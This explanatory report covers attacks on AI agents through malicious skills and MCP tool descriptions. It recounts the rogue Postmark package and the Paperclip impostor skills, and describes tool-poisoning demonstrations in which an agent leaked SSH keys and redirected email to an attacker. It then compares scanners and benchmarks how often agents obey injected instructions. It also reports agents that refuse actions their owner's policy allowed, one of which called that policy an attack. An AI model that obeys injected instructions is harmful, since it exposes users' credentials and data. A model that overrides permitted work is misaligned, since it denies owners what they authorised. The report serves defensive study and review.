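Koi also says that users came to trust the tool over its 15 earlier versions, during months of good behaviour. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, dates the developer's upload of the package to 15 September, two days before the harmful version. If that is right, the package had hardly any time to earn trust, and users probably trusted it mainly because of Postmark's name.

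The scale is uncertain too. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. Paubox, an email security company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which suggests that the package was available for little more than a week. Koi contacted the developer, who deleted the package without replying, but copies already installed kept forwarding users' email.

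### The Paperclip clones

The family of skills with 1.7 million downloads imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that on 2 July 2026 someone registered the domain getpaperclipp.com, created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai (the real one is paperclipai) and copied Paperclip's entire public repository into it. The skills.sh registry recorded the first installations on 5 July, when the skill files were still exact copies of the originals.

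On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that steals credentials. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent would open the guide only when it needed to install Paperclip. In the guide, the attacker described their copy as the only supported version and warned agents not to use the genuine package.

Six of the skills together had 46,600 installations on that day's trending list. At that rate, only a few hundred thousand of the eventual 1.7 million installations could have happened during the harmless period, so most probably came after the change. The total represents fewer than 1.7 million people because the registry counts repeat installations and several of the skills referred users to one another. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were.

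The same attacker uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they became harmful. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. TechRadar reports that Zenity Labs also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for future attacks.

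### Starting from the service's own website

Neither the Postmark nor the Paperclip impostor could easily have put a link on the real company's website. Postmark now tells customers to avoid any package that claims to be from the company but isn't in its official documentation. The Wrenpost customer can apply the same rule by typing in the web address from a parcel receipt, finding Wrenpost's developer pages and following the link to a skill. Searching the registry for the name afterwards would show the impostors again.

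A link from the right website proves that Wrenpost endorses that listing, but the skill could still be carelessly written, and someone could alter it after the customer has checked it. The customer also has to know the right address, since getpaperclipp.com could have carried links of its own. If Wrenpost's site mentions no skill, all three in the registry are probably strangers' work, and the customer should judge them as such.

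### Verified namespaces and publisher badges

To publish in the official MCP Registry, a catalogue run by the protocol's maintainers, a publisher must first prove control of a GitHub account or an internet domain. According to Model Context Protocol's instructions, the server's namespace, the part of its name that identifies its owner, must match that account or domain. Wrenpost could publish com.wrenpost/parcels after proving control of its domain by adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. A developer with the GitHub account "alice" could publish only under io.github.alice. Only the owners of an organisation's GitHub account can publish under its name, so an ordinary employee can't overwrite the company's server.

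The registry stores descriptions of servers, and their code is hosted elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* therefore requires the code package to include the name of its registry entry, which makes it harder for someone to list another person's package as their own.

These checks would have forced the fake Postmark server to appear under the developer's own account or domain. They wouldn't have stopped the Paperclip attacker, who controlled getpaperclipp.com and could have verified it. A verified namespace helps only people who read the whole name and know which domain to expect. It also doesn't show whether the server is safe.

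Badges have similar limits. GitHub's *Organization domain verification* (2018) explains that a "Verified" badge means an organisation owns the domains on its profile. For apps in its Marketplace, GitHub also confirms an email address and requires two-factor authentication, but it warns users that it doesn't inspect the code. Other sites may check much less. ClawKit, an unofficial skill catalogue, labels O'Reilly's test skill "Official Verified" on its page *What Would Elon Do?*, directly above a description of the skill as a security demonstration.

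### Digital signatures

A publisher signs a skill by combining the file with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds, to produce a short string called a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed since it was signed.

A signature protects the Wrenpost customer against tampering between Wrenpost and the registry, provided the customer got the public key from Wrenpost, since a key that arrives with the skill could belong to anyone. A valid signature also doesn't show that the instructions in the file are safe. The engineer in Paris could have put a valid signature on the fake Postmark server.

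A digest is weaker, because it doesn't show who made the file. OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* reports that OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.1 could install plugins (code packages that extend OpenClaw itself) from ClawHub without checking even their integrity. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this.

Trusted publishing is a newer method, in which a registry accepts a release from an automated process in a named GitHub repository, so the publisher doesn't need to store a long-lived credential there. It gives users a record of where the release came from. The Paperclip attacker used it on PyPI. Zenity Labs found that the automated process collected and published files the attacker had prepared by hand, so users received those files instead of the harmless source code on display. The record correctly named the repository, which belonged to the attacker.

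### What the registries had adopted by late 2026

| Registry | Checks on the publisher | Checks on the files |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | A plugin's prefix must match its owner's account; staff review disputed names | Automated scans before release; trusted publishing for plugins |
| skills.sh | None beyond the GitHub account that appears in a skill's name | Audits by three security companies; digests |
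| Official MCP Registry | Proof of control over a GitHub account or domain | The package must name its registry entry |
| GitHub's MCP Registry | The same proof, then a request to GitHub for inclusion | As in the official registry |

ClawHub has changed the most since ClawHavoc. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide, as it stood in November 2026, ClawHub keeps every new release out of search and installation until it passes automated checks. ClawHub also bars publishers from labelling their skills with topics such as "official" or "verified". The rule about prefixes applies only to plugins, and the guide has no step for signing a skill.

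A company that finds someone else using its name on ClawHub can ask staff to intervene. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists acceptable evidence, such as control of a domain, a trademark or the history of a GitHub project. Staff may transfer the name or hide the listing, though they don't promise to. This helps Wrenpost if it notices the impostor, but customers may already have installed the skill by then.

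The scans don't establish who published a skill either. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, they mainly check whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent with each other. A faithful copy of a real skill should pass, because its parts are consistent until the attacker adds something.

The companies Gen, Socket and Snyk audit the listings on skills.sh. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says the site will hide malicious skills from search and warn anyone who opens one directly. SkillSafe, a competitor, notes that other programs can now retrieve the audit results and digests automatically. In March, skills.sh was already advertising security checks, yet the Paperclip clones were on its trending list in July.

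GitHub's registry builds on the official one. To be listed, publishers complete the same namespace check and then email GitHub, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. The official registry was still a preview at the end of November, and its maintainers intend agents to get servers through other catalogues that draw on it. A Wrenpost customer will therefore see the verified name only if their catalogue displays it in full.

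## Reviewing a description for injected instructions

If the customer has followed links from Wrenpost's website to a skill and an MCP server, they know who published them, but someone still has to read both for injected instructions. Even a careful reader can miss some, because the person who approves a tool often sees less text than the model does.

### What an approval window can leave out

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published in April 2025 with a demonstration on the coding agent Cursor. The company's researchers built an MCP server with one tool, which appeared only to add two numbers. The tool's description began with a line about addition, followed by much longer instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the server in an extra input field. One file held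 the settings for the user's other MCP servers, which often include credentials. The other was a private SSH key, used to log in to other machines.

Cursor's agent sent both. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its window showed only a short summary with the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the key, so the call looked to the user like simple addition.

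Invariant Labs tested one client and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Cursor may have changed its window since then. Clients differ, so reviewers have to check what their own client displays. They can request the full tool list, including the input schemas, directly from Wrenpost's server and compare it with what the client shows. A parcel lookup needs a parcel number, but an additional free-text field with no obvious use would be worth asking about.

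Skills can also contain text that the model receives but a reviewer doesn't see. A registry usually displays a skill file as a formatted page, which omits comments and invisible characters, although the model may receive both. *MalSkillBench*, a large collection of test skills, includes a category of attacks hidden this way. A skill can also keep harmful instructions outside its main file, as the Paperclip attacker did by putting them in an installation guide. A reviewer should therefore download the whole folder and open every file in a plain text editor that reveals hidden characters. Hidden text doesn't prove malice, since comments often hold ordinary notes.

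### How one tool's description can change the use of another

In a second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one offered another adding tool. This time the adding tool's description contained instructions for the model to send every message from the email tool to the attacker. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the message to the attacker instead.

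The attack didn't require the agent to call the adding tool. A server's code runs only when the agent calls one of its tools, but a description can affect the model as soon as the client places it in the context, alongside the descriptions from every other server. The agent mentioned the changed address only in the inputs to the email call, so a log that listed only tool names would have shown normal use of a trusted service.

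The same thing could happen to the Wrenpost customer. If the customer also connected a weather server whose description contained an instruction to redirect deliveries, the agent might send a parcel to the wrong address even if it never used the weather server. A review of only Wrenpost's descriptions would miss that instruction.

Approving servers one at a time isn't enough, because one server can interfere with another. With ten servers connected, each could interfere with nine others, which makes 90 possible cases, and each new server adds more. Reviewers need to read all the descriptions together and look for any that refer to another server's tools or data. Some of these references will be innocent, such as advice on using two services together. Disconnecting unused servers is a simple precaution, because it removes their descriptions from the agent's context. Invariant Labs recommends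 technical limits on the data that can pass between servers, though it was selling a product for that purpose.

### An order for reading a skill

Few actions are suspicious in every skill. A backup tool has to upload files, and a password manager has to handle passwords. *MalSkillBench* concludes that the harm usually lies in a mismatch between what a skill does and the task it advertises, so it makes sense to start a review by identifying that task.

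1. Stated purpose. From the name and description, the reviewer lists what the skill needs to read, change and contact. Wrenpost's skill needs a parcel number, sometimes a new address, the user's Wrenpost key and a connection to Wrenpost.
2. Instructions outside that purpose. These include attempts to change the agent's general behaviour, its later sessions or its use of other tools. Instructions to keep something from the user are an especially bad sign, and both of Invariant Labs' poisoned descriptions had them.
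3. Scripts. For each one, the reviewer finds the instruction that runs it, then checks what the script does with the data it receives.
4. Outside links. The reviewer checks who owns each address and whether the agent only reads what it finds there or also follows it. Text that the agent fetches later isn't part of what the reviewer has approved.
5. Requests for secrets. The reviewer checks which credential the skill asks for and where it goes. Wrenpost's key should go only to Wrenpost, and a parcel skill has no use for the user's email password.

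*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for starting with a skill's purpose. It describes a scanner built around small language models that can run on local hardware. The scanner works out what a skill should need before it judges what the skill does. On one test set it caught 96% of the malicious skills, but only 29% when the researchers removed that step. A human reader may depend less on that step, but would still struggle to judge an upload without knowing what the skill was for.

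*MalSkillBench* also includes real examples of instructions outside a skill's purpose. Of its 703 malicious skills from public sources, 12 were designed to control the agent itself. One, a project set-up skill, set the attacker's code to run at the start of every later session. Two others rewrote the agent's purpose so that the agent would promote a project and spread it to other agents.

Forceful wording alone is weaker evidence. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scanner flagged a harmless skill because it had the agent move to the third phase of a task without asking permission, which was a normal part of the skill's workflow.

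A PowerPoint skill described in *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) shows why scripts and instructions need to be read together. The skill told the agent to run a backup script after editing a presentation, and the script sent the user's presentation to an unrelated server. The instruction looks like ordinary caution, and many legitimate scripts upload files, but nothing in the skill's purpose required an outside server. Two scanners that use only fixed rules classified the skill as harmless.

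A reviewer may be able to repair a skill that is vulnerable but not malicious. In *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed repairs for weaknesses in popular skills, and human reviewers judged 65 of 75 effective. One repair failed with two models because it put a warning in the troubleshooting section, which the agents had no reason to consult. A safeguard belongs in the step where the risk arises, as in Wrenpost's instruction to confirm a new address before redirecting a parcel.

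### How automated scanners work

A person can read one skill this way, but a registry with tens of thousands of skills needs software. The simplest scanners use fixed rules to search for patterns, such as the usual location of a private key or a command that downloads and runs a program. They are fast and always give the same result for the same skill, but their rules take little account of what the skill is for.

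Rule-based scanners can flag many harmless skills or miss most malicious ones. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 530 patterns on 1,650 skills. The patterns caught 135 of the 150 malicious skills but also flagged 406 of the 1,500 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues rebuilt ClawHub's own rule engine from its public source code and found that it blocked none of 591 harmless skills but only 66 of 886 malicious ones.

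*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports an even poorer result for MCP servers. A Cisco scanner that applied fixed rules to tool descriptions detected 15.9% of the tampering and had a false-alarm rate of 16.3%, so an alarm was essentially no evidence of tampering. Some of the tampering was in the servers' code, which the scanner couldn't see.

A second method is to have a language model judge the skill. SkillGate sends the model only the passages around each suspicious pattern, which uses 77% fewer tokens than sending every file. Adding the model cut false alarms from 27.1% to 1.13%. It also lowered the share of malicious skills caught from 90% to 76.9%, because the model sometimes rejected correct matches.

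Mecca and colleagues instead gave the model the whole skill. With Claude Sonnet 5, their scanner located all 345 injected instructions in two test sets, 165 from an existing benchmark and 180 generated by the team's own software. Two rival scanners located at most about 31% in either set when limited to fixed rules. The perfect score somewhat overstates the scanner's accuracy, because the team had chosen Sonnet 5 partly for its results on the benchmark cases and had generated the other cases itself. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the scanner found 97.0% of the benchmark cases and 91.7% of the generated ones.

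The scanner also flagged 45 of 130 skills that were supposed to be harmless. Human reviewers upheld 74 of its 87 findings in those skills as real weaknesses, though none appeared malicious. These 74 count as false alarms only if the user is looking for malicious skills rather than vulnerable ones.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a scanner called skill-vetter blocked 6.3% of harmless skills with Qwen3.6 and 30.8% with GPT-5.4. Skill-vetter is itself a skill available to anyone on ClawHub, so a careful user would have to review it before installing it.

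Program analysis follows data through a skill's text and code. Zhao and colleagues' scanner, SCS, uses a language model to translate each relevant instruction into a simple program statement, such as "read this file" or "send this value to that address", and links those statements to the bundled scripts. For each piece of data, SCS tracks whether the source is trusted, whether the content is sensitive and what the skill can do with it. Fixed rules flag dangerous combinations, such as a private file that reaches an outside server. SCS caught the PowerPoint skill this way.

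The translation was correct for 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 instructions, depending on the model. In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones across five models. Its average accuracy was 85.6%, which implies that it also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones.

The last method is to run the skill in isolation and watch what happens. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had an agent work through each skill in a sealed environment for up to five minutes. Monitoring software recorded the programs the agent started, the files it changed and its network traffic. The agent skipped dangerous steps but recorded what the skill had asked for.

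A language model then judged 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. From the text alone, it caught 54 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. Given the records of the run as well, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. Adding the results of fixed rules raised the number caught to 68 without more false alarms. With only 60 harmless skills, though, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 4% to 18%.

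A run in which nothing suspicious happens doesn't prove a skill is safe, because the agent may never reach a harmful step. Running a skill also takes much longer than reading it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that earlier studies of agent skills ran only the skills that a previous stage of analysis had selected.

### How accurate the scanners are

*MalSkillBench* is the largest comparison. Its researchers generated 3,214 of its 3,944 malicious skills, keeping each one only after checking its malicious behaviour in an isolated environment. The rest are the 703 real skills and 27 samples from scanners' own test suites. Its 4,000 harmless skills are popular ones from ClawHub.

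The table puts some of its results beside those from other papers. The test sets differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious / harmless skills | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's engine (rules) | Yang and colleagues | 886 / 591 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 (model) | Yang and colleagues | 886 / 591 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
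| SkillGate (rules, then model) | *SkillGate* | 150 / 1,500 | 76.9% | 1.1% |
| Sentry's scanner (rules and model) | *MalSkillBench* | 3,944 / 4,000 | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| VirusTotal (many antivirus engines) | *MalSkillBench* | 3,944 / 4,000 | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| SkillLite (rules and small model) | Ou and colleagues | 157 / 299 | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| SCS (program analysis) | Zhao and colleagues | 117 / 117 | 95.2% | about 24% |
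| Rules, isolated run and model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 / 60 | 85.0% | 8.3% |

VirusTotal's result depends heavily on the sample. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills, most of which came from a few campaigns that spread recognisable malware. *MalSkillBench* treats scores on real skills alone as misleading because they are a poor guide to how a scanner would handle other attacks. That is fair, although someone installing a skill also has good reason to care about the attacks that criminals have actually used. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate may be low partly because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening.

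Many scanners do worst when the attack is entirely in the instructions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, one of the scanners that ClawHub uses, caught about 99% of the attacks that involved code but 74.8% of those made only of text. This matters for a skill like Wrenpost's, which has no scripts.

Even the same product can score very differently in different tests. With a language model switched on, Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 18% of malicious skills and flagged 0.7% of harmless ones in the *SkillGate* tests, while Truong-Le and colleagues found that it caught 85% and flagged 67%. The two teams used different skills, models and alarm thresholds, so a published accuracy figure may not apply to another user's settings.

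Scanners also often disagree about the same skill. *After the Party* (2026) examined 61,990 ClawHub listings that three scanners had all checked, and found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%). An estimated 24% of the listings that none of the three had flagged deserved a flag by the study's own standard. That standard covers suspicious skills as well as malicious ones, so these listings were not necessarily all malware.

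The details of a scan are often more useful than its verdict. Yang and colleagues found that 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to credentials or local files, much of it routine. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending the service's key back to that service, as Wrenpost's skill also must. In about three quarters of the attacks that model-based scanners missed, the scanner had detected the harmful part but rated it as minor or dismissed it. A reviewer who read the full report could have caught many of these.

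Attackers can evade scanners, but *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) found that tests that run the skill were harder to evade than tests that only read it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. The table shows the results for a hypothetical scanner that checks 10,000 skills, catching 95% of malicious ones and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. It compares two rates of malicious skills, the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found in February across two community registries and the 11.9% in Koi's first count on ClawHub. The counts are averages, so some aren't whole numbers.

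| | 0.16% malicious | 11.9% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 16 | 1,190 |
| Correct alarms | 15.2 | 1,130.5 |
| Harmless skills | 9,984 | 8,810 |
| False alarms | 499.2 | 440.5 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 3% | about 72% |
| Chance that an unflagged skill is malicious | about 1 in 12,000 | about 1 in 140 |

Both columns assume the same scanner. If a share p of skills is malicious, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)). When p is small, there are so many more harmless skills than malicious ones that false alarms on 5% of the harmless skills far outnumber the correct alarms.

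When only 0.16% of skills are malicious, an alarm still raises the chance that a skill is malicious about eighteenfold, to 3%. But for half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could flag no more than about 0.15% of harmless skills. Of the scanners in the earlier table, only VirusTotal and ClawHub's engine flagged a smaller share than that, and they missed most of the malicious skills. If the scanner performed as SkillGate did, about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

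Zhao and colleagues saw a similar drop in practice. When half the skills in their test set were malicious, about 80% of SCS's alarms were correct. SCS then flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills from ClawHub. After running the flagged skills and reviewing them by hand, the team confirmed 627 of them (about 25%) as malicious.

When most flagged skills are harmless, false alarms are a bigger problem for a registry than for one customer. At the 0.16% rate, a registry that removed every flagged skill would remove about 33 harmless ones for each malicious one. A customer choosing among three parcel skills can skip the flagged one if another will do the job. If the flagged skill is Wrenpost's own, the customer should read the finding and compare it with the skill's purpose. The skill is expected to send the Wrenpost key to Wrenpost, but sending it anywhere else is a reason not to install the skill.

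## Testing what an agent does with a harmful description

A customer who reads every line of a Wrenpost skill may still miss an injected instruction, and so may a scanner. The outcome then depends on whether the agent follows the instruction. In published tests, agents followed injected instructions anywhere from under 1% to about 96% of the time, depending on the model, the attack and what the researchers counted as following them.

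### Setting up a test

The customer could run a small version of these tests on their own agent. It would need five things:

1. An isolated environment, with invented parcels, a fake Wrenpost key and no route to real accounts. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, give each run its own container, which holds only the files for that task, and shut it down afterwards.
2. An ordinary task, such as finding out when parcel WP-4471 will arrive. The request has to be innocent, so that any harm must come from the description.
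3. A harmful description. Published benchmarks supply these, so the customer doesn't have to write one.
4. A rule for counting success, fixed in advance. For example, an attack might succeed only if an unwanted redirection request reaches the fake Wrenpost server.
5. A control run, which repeats the task with a harmless version of the description.

Several of the best-known studies report no control runs, and without them an agent that can't do the job may look safe, or one that fails for ordinary reasons may look compromised. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLifeBench*, ran every task with both a clean skill and an altered one. In one set of 60 tasks, where agents had to choose and configure skills, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna finished 19 with the altered skills and 20 with the clean ones, so its low score with the altered skills doesn't show that they did serious damage.

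Controls also show how caution can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *SkillHarm* (June 2026), Ning, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of its tasks with clean skills and 47.6% with poisoned ones. It refused more often than any other model they tested, and an agent that rejects a suspicious skill may also lose the skill's useful parts.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

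*MCPTox* (August 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning. Wang, Gao and colleagues prepared 1,348 harmful cases using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, they added one poisoned description to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tool it chose and what inputs it filled in.

An attack counted as a success if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. Calling the poisoned tool itself counted as a failure, because the attack was meant to work without that call. These calls made up 18.9% of the failures, so some of the attacks counted as failures had still influenced the model.

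The average attack success rate was 36.5% across 16 models, four of which were tested with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%. The rate was 59.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen3-14B with reasoning off had the lowest rate, 5.1%.

Attacks that altered an input to a call the user had requested succeeded 46.7% of the time, more often than attacks that required an unrelated action. This suggests that the model may be less likely to catch a wrong address in a redirection a Wrenpost user requested than to catch a redirection the user never mentioned.

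Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, went further by letting the agents' calls run. They planted a fake secret in a shared folder and set up a server to record anything that reached it. Between 22 and 24 July 2026, they tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios in 12 configurations. Eleven of the configurations were frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

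The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the twelve configurations had overall rates between 23% and 26%, and none checked the descriptions for injected instructions. One framework, AG2, had a rate of only 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that its models tried to make.

### Harmful skill files

Skill-Inject, from February 2026, tests agents on skill files. Each of its 202 cases pairs an ordinary task with a skill that contains an injected instruction. Some instructions, such as deleting all of a user's files, are harmful in any setting. Others, such as sending a copy of a document to an outside server, can be harmful or harmless depending on what the user has authorised. Schmotz and colleagues tested the second kind with no policy on the action, with a policy forbidding it, and with a policy allowing it.

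| Model, February 2026 | Acted, no policy | Acted, policy forbade it | Acted, policy allowed it | Finished the user's task, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 96.1% |
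| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 64.8% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, where rates without a policy run from 8.6% to 67.6%. The paper's prose gives a higher range, 41% to 79%, and doesn't explain the difference.

Forbidding the action made most of these models less likely to take it, though GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still did so nearly half the time. Opus 4.5, by contrast, almost never took the action when the policy allowed it, and in at least one run it described the policy itself as part of an attack. A rate near zero is therefore not always desirable, since an agent that ignores its owner's permission is less useful.

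For instructions that are harmful in any setting, the rate at which agents carried them out in a single run ranged from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Agents were more likely to carry out a harmful action when it was in a bundled script than when the skill file stated it, often because they ran the script without reading it. Tests that use only plain-text instructions would miss this weakness.

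In August 2026, Yang, Fu and colleagues reported far higher rates in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They tested two agents available to engineers at Transurban, a toll-road company: Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. The researchers prepared 2,826 harmful skills and obtained 5,629 completed runs, in which they asked the agent to build a simple web app. They approved all its actions in advance and stopped it after 120 seconds.

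Gemini CLI acted on the harmful step in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code did so in 71.6% to 74.0%. Qwen Code's rate varied by type of harm. It was 38.5% for skills that sent data out and 84.7% for skills that helped an attacker avoid detection.

Two features of the design probably raised the rates. The request told the agent to look through the files and available skills before starting, which made it more likely to encounter the harmful step. The researchers also counted an agent as having acted if it only said it would. All the skills presented the harmful step in the same way, so another framing could produce quite different rates. The study reports no matched runs with harmless skills, so it doesn't show whether Gemini CLI treated a harmful step differently from a routine one.

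### How the judges changed the result

Yang and colleagues used three small language models to judge the 5,629 transcripts, which were too many for people to read quickly. Each judge had to quote a line from the transcript as evidence, and software rejected any quote that didn't appear there. A run counted as a successful attack if at least two judges labeled it as one.

| Judge | Gemini CLI runs it counted as obedient | Qwen Code runs it counted as obedient |
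|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |

If the study had used only one judge, it could have reported that Qwen Code obeyed in about a fifth of runs or in nearly all of them, depending on the judge.

The researchers measured the judges' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). P is the share of verdict pairs that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given the overall share of yes verdicts. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

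For Gemini CLI, κ was 0.51, which counts as moderate agreement. Working back from the published figures gives a match in about 94% of pairs of verdicts, but the judges said yes so often that chance alone would have produced 88%. For Qwen Code, κ was −0.06, with about 51% of pairs matching compared with 53% expected by chance.

The transcripts explain much of the difference. Gemini CLI usually stated that it would carry out the step. Qwen Code often mentioned the step and then turned to the web app, which a lenient judge could count as acceptance but a strict one could not. The majority figure for Qwen Code is close to Gemma's own, probably because Llama counted nearly every response as acceptance and Mistral usually didn't, so Gemma's judgment decided the majority.

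To check the majority vote, one of the researchers labelled 220 runs on which the judges had split, without seeing their votes, and agreed with the majority on 93.6% of them. Estimates based on those labels were 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 70.9%, plus or minus about five points, for Qwen Code. The upper figures of 96.1% and 74.0% come from a final rule that added back runs in which the agent had clearly committed to the step but two judges had missed it.

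The human check supports the counts of declared intent. It can't show how often a declaration would have led to harm.

### Noticing a threat and missing the instruction

Qwen Code did not act on the harmful step in 732 runs, and Gemini CLI did not in 111. Most of these 843 runs were not clearly successful defences. In 421 of them the agent never mentioned the step, and in another 236 it mentioned the step but neither refused nor committed to it. Only 112 contained an explicit safety refusal, or 1.99% of all completed runs.

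In the remaining 74 runs, all with Qwen Code, the agent skipped the step as irrelevant to building a web app. It hadn't recognised an attack, but checking whether a step is relevant to the task is sensible.

Missing a harmful instruction gives an agent little protection, because it may read the instruction next time. Ning and colleagues therefore report how often harm occurred across all runs and across only the runs in which the agent used the poisoned file. In 192 of their cases, the harm appeared only when the agent used the skill again in a later session. In those cases, Opus 4.7 caused harm in 9.4% of all runs but in 41.5% of the runs in which it used the file, which implies that it used the file in less than a quarter of runs.

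In tests by Schmotz and colleagues, attacks succeeded least often against the old GPT-4 model, which also had the lowest rate of finishing users' tasks. Many of the skill files were too long for it, so it missed both the attacks and the legitimate instructions.

Refusals were rare in 2025. In MCPTox, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. Refusals have become more common in some newer models. Shaikh and Montaruli recorded 223 explicit refusals in the 522 runs where Claude Opus 4.8 resisted, compared with 17 in the 453 runs where the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A model may still obey an instruction that it recognizes as injected. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed in only 10 runs, but in 4 of those it identified the text as an injected instruction and then made the harmful call.

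### Attempted and completed harm

"Success" in these studies can mean that an agent announced a harmful action, chose it, attempted it or completed it. Readers can't compare the success rates without knowing which meaning each study uses.

Yang and colleagues checked separately whether agents had executed the harmful command, and found evidence of it in one run out of 5,629. They attribute the low number to the time limit and the restrictions of the test environment, which often stopped an agent after it had declared its intention. This explanation is plausible, so the single confirmed case is a poor guide to how often agents would execute the command outside the test. The 96% figure is also a poor guide, because nobody knows how many of the declared intentions the agents would have carried out.

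Shaikh and Montaruli could follow an attack further. Of their 2,113 successful attacks, 255 delivered the planted secret to the recording server, and another 487 contacted the server but delivered no secret. In the other 1,371, the agent made a harmful call or read a protected file, but the server recorded no contact.

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in 2.8% of the runs with a verdict, far below the headline rate of 22.9%. But the lower rate is a misleading estimate of the real danger. In 1,067 runs, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, and the researchers had built that tool to log the request and send nothing. An attacker's version could have sent whatever it received.

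The clearest evidence that an attack did harm comes from checking the environment after the agent has finished, as Ning and colleagues did. In their single-session tests, an average of 30.1% of runs across six agents ended with both the user's task and the attack complete. After such a run, a Wrenpost customer would have the right delivery date and no obvious reason to look further.

### Do more capable models obey more readily?

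Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are often more vulnerable to harmful descriptions, because the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions. Their best evidence is that switching on reasoning raised the attack's success rate in all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, by between 22 and 35 percentage points.

Model size alone had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rates were 41.8% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. Weak models may also carry out fewer harmful requests because these can take several correct steps, and the models may make the same mistakes they would make on a legitimate task.

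Ning and colleagues also worry that as agents get better at finding and using the right file in a skill, they will reach poisoned files more often, unless their resistance to those files improves too.

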